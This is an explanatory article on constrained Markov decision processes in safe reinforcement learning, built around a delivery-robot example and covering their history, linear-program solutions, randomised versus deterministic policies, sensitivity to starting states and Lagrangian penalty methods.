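# Constrained Markov decision processes: choosing a policy by reward under a safety-cost budget

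## Rewards, costs and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making over time in which a decision-maker seeks as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a fixed budget. The option with the highest reward may therefore be ruled out because it exceeds the budget. In safety work the cost measures harm or unsafe events; elsewhere it may measure money, energy or delay. The model comes from operations research and telecommunications. It has since become the usual way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

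### States, actions and policies

The CMDP extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. We can illustrate the parts with a hypothetical delivery robot that carries one parcel per trip from a depot to a customer.

The state, s, consists of everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's location and battery charge. An action, a, is something the decision-maker can do in that state, such as turning left or waiting. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. If the robot starts over a crossing, it might have a 0.9 probability of being on the far side a minute later and a 0.1 probability of still waiting for people to pass. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The modeller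 can still account for relevant history, such as the minutes already spent among pedestrians, by including it in the state.

After each action the decision-maker receives a reward, r(s, a), which is a single number. A policy, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities: π(a | s) is the chance of taking action a in state s. An episode is one complete run of the task from start to end, which for the robot means one trip. The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Since chance enters into the transitions, and sometimes into the policy too, two trips under the same policy can bring different totals, and so a policy's return is the average over episodes:

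J_r(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last step, and E is the average over all episodes π can produce, each weighted by its probability.

Some tasks have no natural end. A controller that balances a power grid runs indefinitely, and its total reward could grow without limit. The common remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

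J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. A third convention uses the average reward per step over a very long run instead of the total. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists all three as usual choices. The choice matters more than it may seem once there is a budget.

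### The cost and its budget

A CMDP adds a cost function, c(s, a), to everything above, giving a cost alongside the reward at every step. In what follows, the cost is zero or more. It can grow with exposure, as when each minute in a risky place costs 1, or it can mark a single event. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. If failure ends the episode and costs are not discounted, the average total cost is the probability of failure.

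The mean cost of a policy, J_c(π), has the same formula as its return, with c in place of r. The budget, d, is the largest mean cost that the rule allows. The whole problem fits on two lines:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π

subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A designer with several worries can write several cost functions, c₁ to c_m, each with its own budget, d₁ to d_m. The feasible set is then the set of policies that meet every limit:

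Π_C = {π : J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m}

A policy is feasible if its true mean costs, rather than estimates of them, are within budget. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. For the discounted problem, Achiam and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that, under mild technical conditions, it is enough to search among stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone and apply the same rule at every step.

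Reward and cost need no common unit, so reward can be in euros and cost in minutes. Slack in one budget cannot offset an overrun in another. Among policies that meet every budget, only return affects the choice. With a budget of 2, for example, a policy with mean cost 1.9 beats one with mean cost 0.1 if its return is even slightly higher. A designer who prefers the safer policy needs a tighter budget or a different objective.

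The mathematics also does not determine the budget d. Ray and colleagues describe the thresholds as values that people select, and Mahajan and Seymour (2026) say in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that the model requires, in practice, an explicit, measurable cost signal and a corresponding budget. The limit applies to the average cost over everything that can happen from the start of the task. Gan and Mandal (2026) observe in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones under such a limit, which is one reason other researchers instead limit the cost of the worst episodes or of every step.

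A budget can also be impossible to meet. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy is feasible, but Zadorojniy (2004), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications*, notes that there may be no feasible policy from some starting states, and that a policy that is optimal from one starting state may break the limit from another. An ordinary MDP typically has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. For the robot, moving the depot could make a previously acceptable policy exceed the budget.

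The original papers state the same problem with notation and signs that differ from those used here. The budget is b in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and V in Zadorojniy's thesis. The 2026 paper also puts a minus sign in front of the reward, so lower values are better, and much of the older literature minimises one cost and limits others.

### A delivery robot with two routes

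Suppose the delivery robot has two routes to its customer. The fast route cuts through a pedestrian zone, where the robot could bump into somebody. On this route the robot earns a reward of 10 per trip and spends 5 minutes in the zone. The slow route avoids the zone, but the robot earns only 4 because the parcel arrives later. The cost is the undiscounted number of minutes in the zone, and the operator has set a budget of d = 2, so the robot may spend at most 2 minutes there per trip on average.

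| Policy | Return, J_r (reward per trip) | Mean cost, J_c (minutes in the zone per trip) | Within the budget of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fast route | 10 | 5 | No, 3 minutes over |
| Always the slow route | 4 | 0 | Yes, 2 minutes unspent |

The fast route has a much higher return than the slow one, but it exceeds the budget because it puts the robot among pedestrians for 5 minutes per trip. Raising its reward from 10 to 1,000 per trip would not change that. The operator must therefore choose the slow route if these are the only two policies available. A robot that mixes the routes from trip to trip can earn more than the slow route's 4 and still keep to the budget.

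The example also shows why the operator should count undiscounted minutes. Suppose each step lasts one minute and the operator discounts the cost with γ = 0.9. If the zone begins at the depot door, the five minutes add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, and the fast route still exceeds the budget of 2. If the robot first drives for ten minutes along ordinary streets, the same five minutes in the zone add up to only about 1.4. The fast route would then meet the budget, although pedestrians are as exposed as before. A discounted budget can make sense for a process without an end, but it does not limit the minutes per trip.

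### From operations research to safe reinforcement learning

Constraints on Markov decision processes (MDPs) predate modern reinforcement learning. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces their history through linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Several researchers applied linear programming to MDPs in 1960. In 1970 the operations researcher Cyrus Derman included a chapter on constrained problems in a book on Markovian decision processes, and Kallenberg regards that chapter as the starting point for the subject. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, then gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often the process takes each action in each state. Unlike earlier methods, their algorithm works even when a fixed deterministic policy can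 leave the process settling into one of several separate groups of states.

Road engineers in Arizona used closely related methods soon afterwards. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, describe a system that produced maintenance policies for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile highway network. In its first year, fiscal 1980–81, the system saved 14 million dollars, almost a third of the state's road preservation budget. As Wang and Zaniewski (1996) explain in *20/30 Hindsight*, it modelled pavement wear and improvement as a Markov process and used linear programming to find the cheapest maintenance that would keep the network at specified standards. This problem has the same structure as the robot's, but the objective is to minimise spending and the constraint is on road condition.

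Many of the next cases came from telecommunications, because network operators nearly always have conflicting goals. In *Optimality Results for a Simple Flow Control Problem*, Ma and Makowski (1987) used a constrained MDP to model a queue whose controller maximises throughput while keeping the average queue length within a bound. They showed that the best strategy is a threshold policy that brings the average up to that bound. Such problems were harder in networks that carried voice, video and data together, because each kind of traffic has its own needs. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how some of these networks guaranteed a user bounds on delay and loss by contract, as long as the user's traffic kept to agreed terms. Zadorojniy's thesis treats a wireless case in which a phone needs fewer repeat transmissions at high power but saves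 its battery at low power, so the designer minimises delay under a limit on average power.

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which brings together the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to upper limits on the others. Most later papers on safe reinforcement learning take their definition of a constrained Markov decision process from this book.

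The classical methods suit problems with known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, but a robot that uses reinforcement learning to learn from camera images has neither. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues applied Altman's formulation to neural network policies. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without doing harm. They called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable. They also released OpenAI's *Safety Gym* with the paper, a set of simulated robot tasks that report reward and cost separately. This let researchers compare their methods on the same tasks.

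Ray and colleagues argued for separating rewards from costs partly because engineers normally treat a safety requirement as a limit to respect, apart from the measure of performance. They also argued that costs are easier to reuse. A cost for striking a human being applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They then addressed an objection from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their users intend. The objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can produce an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and conjectured that the separation might make safety requirements easier to learn. The objection still applies wherever the cost function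 omits a harm, since a policy can then meet its budget and still do that harm.

The CMDP formalism has spread since 2015, when a survey by García and Fernández listed explicit constraints as one of four approaches to safety, alongside worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and a residual group. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) described reward maximisation under safety constraints as a prevalent approach, and in 2025 Kushwaha and colleagues wrote that CMDPs had become the prevalent formalism in the field. Gan and Mandal, who want a stronger guarantee than the standard model offers, still called the formalism central in November 2026.

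The CMDP model now has uses well beyond robotics. In spacecraft landing, planners can cap the probability of a crash by giving a crash a cost of 1. Companies that run online services set "error budgets" for slow or failed responses, and may freeze new releases once a budget runs out. *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018) treats bidding for display space with a fixed sum to spend as a CMDP. In neuroscience, Mahajan and Seymour use the model to study how animals pursue reward while a separate fear system limits cumulative pain.

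## Why the highest-return policy can be rejected

The decision-maker first rules out every policy whose mean cost exceeds the budget d, then compares the returns of the rest. The delivery robot therefore cannot always take the fast route, because that policy's mean cost exceeds d even though its return is 10.

When the budget d rules out every policy with the top return, the best remaining policy has a mean cost of exactly d. Any policy with a mean cost below d can be improved by running a top-return policy instead on a small, randomly chosen fraction of episodes. Return and mean cost both rise in proportion to that fraction, so a small enough fraction raises the return while keeping the mean cost within d. This improvement relies on randomization, and in many problems the best policy is also randomized.

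### Mixing the two routes

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the fast route on a given trip. Then

return = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

mean cost = 5p

The budget of 2 requires 5p ≤ 2, so p can be at most 0.4. Return rises with p, so the best choice is p = 0.4. The mean cost is then 2 and the mean return is 6.4. Over 100 trips, the robot would take the fast route about 40 times, spend about 200 minutes in the pedestrian zone and collect a total return of about 640.

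The only feasible policy that never randomises, always slow, returns 4, so randomising raises the return by 60 percent under the same budget. Each extra minute of budget adds 1.2 units of reward (6 more reward for 5 more minutes). This rate is also the multiplier when a designer includes a penalty for cost in the reward.

The robot never actually spends 2 minutes in the zone. It spends 5 minutes there on some trips and none on the others.

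### Occupancy measures and the linear program

With two routes the answer takes a line of algebra. A problem with thousands of states needs a general method, and the classical one stops treating the policy as the unknown. It works instead with the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

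Here P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) is the probability that the process is in state s and the decision-maker takes action a at step 1. The factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. Return and mean cost become weighted sums of these shares:

(1 − γ) J_r(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

(1 − γ) J_c(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a)

Both sums run over all state-action pairs. Doubling the share of time spent on a pair doubles its contribution to both sums, which is why we can use linear programming.

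The shares cannot be just any numbers, because the robot can only be in a place if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. Write β(s) for the probability that an episode starts in state s. Starting there contributes (1 − γ)β(s) to the time spent in s. Arrivals contribute the time spent in every earlier state and action, multiplied by the chance of moving from there to s and by γ, since an arrival comes one step later. The two contributions give one flow equation for each state, and the whole problem becomes:

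maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)β(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s, where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′
- Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

*Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) credits this program to Altman's 1999 book. The program's budget is also multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 2 becomes 0.02, and forgetting the factor makes the limit a hundred times too loose. Some authors drop the factor everywhere, so that ρ is the discounted number of visits and the budget stays at d.

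Once a computer has solved the program, the policy follows by division:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

If the robot spends 10 percent of its time at a junction and turns left there for 3 of those 10 percentage points, the policy turns left at the junction with probability 0.3. If the total for a state is zero, the policy never reaches that state, and the program does not determine which action to take there.

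The same division explains why a policy need not depend on the past. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, starts from an arbitrary policy, possibly history-dependent, and computes its occupancy measure. He then applies the formula above to that measure to get a memoryless policy. The flow equations for this policy have only one solution, and the original occupancy measure satisfies them, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure. They therefore have the same return and mean cost.

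For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives a version without discounting. It has separate variables for each step. The first step's shares must match the starting distribution, and each later step's shares must match what flows in from the step before. If we treat the choice at the depot as the only decision, the robot's trip needs just two variables, ρ(depot, fast) and ρ(depot, slow), which must add up to 1. The program maximises 10ρ(depot, fast) + 4ρ(depot, slow) subject to 5ρ(depot, fast) ≤ 2. The solution is ρ(depot, fast) = 0.4 and ρ(depot, slow) = 0.6, as before.

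The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair, so 2,500 states with 7 actions each give 17,500 variables. Computers routinely solve linear programs of that size. However, the method requires the transition probabilities and few enough states to list.

### One budget, one randomised choice

With one budget, a policy for 2,500 states never has to randomise in more than one of them. This is because a linear program of this kind, if it has a solution, has one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At a corner, the number of variables above zero is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that each variable be zero or more.

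Suppose the policy visits all 2,500 states. There are 2,500 flow equations and one budget constraint, so at most 2,501 variables are above zero. Each visited state needs at least one of these variables, because the policy must take some action there. Only one variable is left over, so at most one state can have two actions in use. The same holds if the policy never visits some states, because leaving them out lowers the number of equations and the number of states equally. If the policy leaves part of the budget unused, the unused amount is the extra variable, and the policy doesn't randomise in any state.

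In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove a general form of this for discounted problems, including some with infinitely many states. With M constraints, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With two budgets, the policy may therefore need to randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) gives the matching result for long-run averages.

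Deterministic policies, which never randomise, lie at the corners of the set of occupancy measures. A single budget cuts through that set, and the best point on the cut lies on a line between two corners. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) show in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* that, under mild conditions, a problem with J limits on undiscounted costs has an optimal solution that mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies. With one budget, the robot mixes two policies, always fast and always slow.

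An operator can randomise in two ways. The robot can follow one policy that chooses its action at random in a single state, or the operator can draw one of two deterministic policies at the start of each episode and keep to it until the end. With suitable probabilities, both methods give the same average reward and cost. The second may be easier to check, because a tester can examine each policy separately and then calculate the mean cost of the mixture.

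### The best policy depends on where episodes start

Under a budget, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. Szepesvári shows why with a two-state example. The decision-maker can stay or move right in the left state, but can only stay in the right state. He sets γ = 0, so only the first step counts.

Moving right or already being in the right state earns a reward of 1, and staying left earns 0. Szepesvári states the constraint as a second reward that must average at least zero. This report uses costs and a budget instead, adding 1 to every cost and to the budget to avoid negative costs. Staying left then has a cost of 1, moving right has a cost of 2, being in the right state has a cost of 0, and the budget is 1.

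Without the budget, moving right is always best. If every episode starts on the left, however, moving right costs 2 and the budget rules it out. Now let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying when there. Then

return = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp

mean cost = βp + 2β(1 − p) = β(2 − p)

The mean cost is within the budget when the staying probability p is at least (2β − 1)/β. Return falls as p rises, so the best policy within the budget uses the smallest p that meets this condition.

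| Probability of starting left, β | Best staying probability, p | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 1 |

The best way to act in the left state changes from row to row, even though its actions, rewards and costs stay the same. This happens because all episodes share one budget. Episodes that start on the right incur no cost, so the more of them there are, the more moves from the left the budget can cover.

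The example also shows how much banning randomised policies can lower the return. With β = 0.51, the best randomised policy earns 0.98. The only feasible deterministic policy is to stay, which earns 0.49, the lowest return of any policy in the example.

### When the starting population changes

An auditor who finds a policy within budget has checked it for only one mix of starting states. Suppose somebody tuned the policy in the two-state example for β = 0.6, so that it stays with probability 1/3. If β, the share of episodes starting on the left, then rises to 0.8, the policy's mean cost becomes 0.8 × (2 − 1/3), or about 1.33, which is a third over the budget. A policy tuned for β = 0.8 but used at β = 0.6 stays within budget, with a mean cost of 0.75, but it earns a reward of only 0.55, while the policy tuned for β = 0.6 would earn 0.8.

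There is a simple way to foresee such failures. For a fixed policy, the mean cost over all episodes is the average of the mean costs from each starting state, weighted by how often episodes start there:

J_c(π) = Σ β(s) J_c(π, s)

where J_c(π, s) is the mean cost of episodes that start in s. As Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, this is linear in the starting distribution, so each budget draws a flat boundary between the populations for which the policy is feasible and those for which it is not.

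If the robot's operator opens a second depot, the same policy can go over budget. If trips from the old depot average 1 minute in the pedestrian zone and trips from the new one average 6, the mean cost is 1 + 5q minutes, where q is the share of trips from the new depot. The policy then meets the budget of 2 minutes as long as q is at most 0.2. It passes at q = 0.1, with a mean of 1.5 minutes, but fails at q = 0.3, with a mean of 2.5. An audit that recorded only the overall average of 1.5 would not show this risk. If the audit records the mean cost for each depot, anyone can recalculate the overall mean when the mix changes, provided that trips from each depot still go as they did before.

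Tercan and Ozay tested the effect on a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright at the surface of a pool. They set separate limits on time under water and motor effort. They computed the best policy for starts near the top and found that it broke the effort limit under most other starting distributions. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little effort to stay up, so the policy could use a lot of effort in the rare states further down and still meet the limit. When more episodes started further down, the policy used that much effort more often and exceeded the limit.

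They then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best attainable return. The policy computed for starts near the top did so in 33 percent of cases, and the one for evenly spread starts in 51 percent. The policy for starts at the bottom did so in only 1 percent, because although it met the limits for a wider range of starts, its caution reduced its return. A safety auditor needs to know whether a policy breaks a limit or is too cautious, and this single score does not distinguish the two.

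Finding out how far an old policy's return falls short of the best possible under a new mix of starting states would normally require solving the whole problem again. Tercan and Ozay show that the solution for the original mix also gives an upper limit on the best return under any other mix. On 100 randomly generated problems, the median gap between this limit and the true value was about 0.3 percent even for the most distant mixes. They leave changes in how the environment responds to actions to later work.

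New starting points can also mean that some episodes begin in states the policy never reached before. The linear program left the choice of action open in those states, so the policy may take whatever action the software filled in.

### Objections to randomising

Many people would be uneasy about a robot that decides at random whether to drive among pedestrians. Szepesvári grants that in many applications "randomization is just too hard to sell". He notes that a company can make its random choices reproducible by storing the numbers that generated them, but it still has to explain to a customer why a choice came out as it did, and to answer for the result. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

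Surveys suggest that people are uneasy about lotteries. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half of them read that the clinic would draw names, and half that a committee of doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, mean agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and it was higher for the committee in every country. Part of that gap may reflect a preference for giving the doses to those who would benefit most, rather than a dislike of chance.

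*Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2022) removed that advantage. In the study, 1,324 online workers voted on how to award a bonus to half of their group. All the procedures were equally unpredictable in practice, but 61 percent preferred a game of rock-paper-scissors or a contest at guessing someone's taste in paintings to an open lottery. Only 43 percent preferred an opaque and plainly arbitrary algorithm to the lottery. So people wanted something that looked like a reason, and did not object to unpredictability as such.

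These experiments concern how goods are shared, not how a robot chooses a route. The objection applies most directly where the random choice decides who bears a risk. A pedestrian hit on a fast trip is unlikely to find it comforting that the average was within budget. But the pedestrian would have the same complaint about any policy that sometimes uses the zone, random or not, so part of the objection is to a budget that allows 2 minutes on average.

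An operator can sometimes avoid randomising without reducing the return. The 1989 paper on past-dependent policies proves that, with a single limit on a long-run average, a suitable round-robin policy is as good as the best randomised one. The robot could follow a fixed rota of two fast trips and three slow ones. Every five trips it would spend 10 minutes in the zone and earn 32, which again averages 2 minutes and 6.4 per trip. Anyone could check the rota in advance, though a customer whose parcel goes on a slow trip would still get no explanation that relates to the parcel.

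A better substitute for randomising may be available when the state contains a finely graded measurement. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study problems in which no single state ever has a positive probability, as with an exact weight or temperature. They prove that in such problems, if rewards are discounted and bounded, every randomised policy can be matched by a deterministic one with the same return and the same costs. The deterministic policy uses variation in the state in place of a random draw. The robot could, for example, send the lightest 40 percent of parcels by the fast route. Sending the most urgent 40 percent instead would give customers a reason they could accept, and the return might exceed 6.4, because speed is worth more for urgent parcels.

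Switching off a policy's randomness after training can push its cost over the budget. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops methods for doing this and reports good results on control tasks, but those results do not justify always replacing a random choice with its likelier option. If the robot's budget were 3 minutes, its best policy would take the fast route with probability 0.6. Replacing that choice with the likelier route would make the robot always go fast, at a cost of 5 minutes. The deterministic version is a new policy, so it needs its own check against the budget.

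### The price of forbidding it

If an operator requires a deterministic policy, solving the linear program is no longer enough, because its optimal solution may be a randomised policy. Trying every deterministic policy is generally impractical because a problem with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ of them.

A fast method for finding the best deterministic policy is unlikely to exist. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one. His proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some round trip through a network visits every point exactly once.

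Szepesvári gives a short version of the argument, using a network of N points in which each point is a state and each outgoing link is an action. The traveller receives a reward of 1 on each departure from the starting point. A deterministic policy either never returns there, for a total discounted reward of 1, or returns every m steps, for a total of 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints, a lower bound and an upper bound, require this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy can meet both only if it returns after exactly N steps, having visited every point once. A fast method for deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would therefore also decide whether the network has a loop that visits every point once. Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can mix shorter and longer loops to reach the required total.

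The difficulty of finding a deterministic policy depends on the number of constraints. McMahan (2025) states in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with one constraint, and that finding even a feasible one can be NP-hard with two or more. With a single budget d on mean cost, feasibility is easy to check by ignoring the reward, finding the policy with the lowest mean cost, and comparing that cost with d. Finding that policy is an ordinary MDP problem with a deterministic solution. The hardness also doesn't affect an auditor who already has a particular policy and knows the transition probabilities, because computing the policy's mean cost only requires solving a set of linear equations.

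For a single budget, McMahan's 2024 paper gave an approximation method that stays within the limit and comes as close to the best deterministic return as the user asks. Its running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size and the accuracy requested. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for nearly 25 years. The 2025 paper extended the result to any fixed number of constraints. The policy it finds earns at least as much as the best feasible deterministic policy, but its cost may exceed each budget by up to a chosen margin ε.

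The 2025 method gives the policy a running budget. At each step, the policy picks an action and assigns an allowance to every possible next state, so that the action's cost plus the average allowance stays within the current budget. Choosing the allowances exactly is as hard as packing a knapsack with the most valuable items under a weight limit. McMahan therefore rounds them to a grid, which makes the calculation manageable and produces the margin ε.

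The resulting policy is deterministic, but its action in a given state depends on the remaining allowance, so an operator who wants to explain an action must also keep a record of the allowance. Tracking the allowance doesn't help when there is no history to condition on. At the depot, the robot has only one decision to make, and its best deterministic policy still earns 4.

A polynomial-time method can still be slow. With one budget, McMahan's bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the bound by 64. With two budgets, the factor is 1,024. An operator who cannot tolerate any overrun can run the method with each budget lowered by ε, which keeps the true costs within the original limits. This sacrifices some return, and the method will occasionally find no policy even though a feasible one exists.

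## Can a penalty in the reward replace the budget?

Most reinforcement learning software maximises a single number, so it would be convenient to fold the cost into the reward. The designer picks a multiplier λ and trains on r − λc instead of r, so each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process with no budget. Solving it sometimes gives the same policy as the budget would, but for the delivery robot with a budget of 2 minutes, no value of λ does this reliably.

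### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian connects the two problems. It charges λ for each unit of mean cost above the budget and credits λ for each unit below it:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

At a fixed price, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest penalised return, J_r − λJ_c. For a robot that takes the fast route with probability p,

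L = 4 + 6p − λ(5p − 2) = 4 + 2λ + (6 − 5λ)p

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. A feasible policy has J_c ≤ d, so its L is at least as high as its return. D(λ) is therefore a ceiling on the return of any feasible policy, for every λ ≥ 0. For the robot, the ceiling is 7 at λ = 1 and 8 at λ = 2. If a supplier claims a return of 7.5 within the budget of 2 minutes, an auditor can tell that the claim is false because it exceeds the ceiling of 7.

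The lowest ceiling is 6.4, at λ = 1.2, and it equals the return of the best feasible policy. We write λ* for the λ that gives the lowest ceiling. Economists call it a shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best attainable value improves when the constraint is relaxed. For the robot, each extra minute of budget adds 1.2 units of reward as long as the budget is below 5 minutes. Above 5 minutes, the robot always takes the fast route, so extra budget adds no reward and the shadow price is zero.

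The price has units, here reward per minute. If the operator recorded the cost in seconds, the same price would be 0.02.

A designer can bound λ* without solving the problem, given one policy that leaves part of the budget unused. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) contains a short proof. At λ*, the Lagrangian credits the cautious policy for its unused budget, and even with that credit the policy cannot score above the best feasible return. Rearranging gives

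λ* ≤ (best feasible return − cautious policy's return) / (cautious policy's unused budget)

The slow route leaves 2 minutes unused, so the upper bound on λ* is (6.4 − 4)/2 = 1.2, which happens to be exact. A designer who does not yet know the 6.4 can use the highest conceivable return, 10, instead and conclude that λ* is at most 3.

### Zero duality gap

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest ceiling and the best feasible return. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for discounted problems if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The robot's slow route satisfies Slater's condition. The theorem also assumes that the designer may choose any randomised policy.

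The proof uses the curve of best return against budget. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so for any two budgets, some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the two best policies. Its return and mean cost are also halfway between theirs. This policy therefore meets the middle budget, and the best return there is at least the average of the other two. The curve therefore never bends upwards, so a straight line can touch it at d and lie on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is λ*.

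The argument fails if the operator forbids randomising. The robot's best return is then 4 for every budget below 5 minutes and jumps to 10 when the budget reaches 5 minutes. With a budget of 2 minutes, the best deterministic policy earns 4 while the lowest ceiling is still 6.4, a gap of 2.4.

A neural network also restricts the choice of policies, though usually less severely. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state. The resulting error in the occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99, so a flexible enough network makes the gap as small as the designer likes. This result concerns the policies a network can represent, which training may not find.

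Other researchers have proved similar equalities for variants of the problem. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) covers decision-makers that cannot observe the full state, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) covers some criteria that give bad outcomes extra weight. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) covers limits on the probability of an event, but its proof requires the best value to change continuously with the limit.

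### Why the right price can give the wrong policy

A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but this gives the designer little help in finding a policy, as the robot example shows. The robot's penalised returns, J_r − λJ_c, are as follows.

| Price, λ | Always fast | Always slow | Fast with probability 0.4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
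| 1.1 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.2 | Always fast |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | All tie |
| 1.3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.8 | Always slow |

With a penalty slightly below 1.2, the robot always goes fast and spends 5 minutes in the zone. With a penalty slightly above 1.2, it never enters the zone and earns only 4. At exactly 1.2, all policies have the same penalised return, so software that maximises it may choose the policy that always goes fast, which is 3 minutes over budget.

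In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". At any fixed weight, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy either exceeds the budget or earns less reward than the best randomised policy within it, a solver that returns a deterministic policy has not solved the constrained problem. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state more generally that every solution of the constrained problem is optimal for the penalised problem at the right weight, λ*, but other policies may be optimal there too. The weight is therefore sufficient only when the penalised problem has a single optimal policy.

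Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still randomise evenly, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own. Similarly, every robot policy scores the same when the penalty is 1.2, but if the robot goes fast more than 40 percent of the time, it exceeds the budget and the designer has a reason to raise the penalty.

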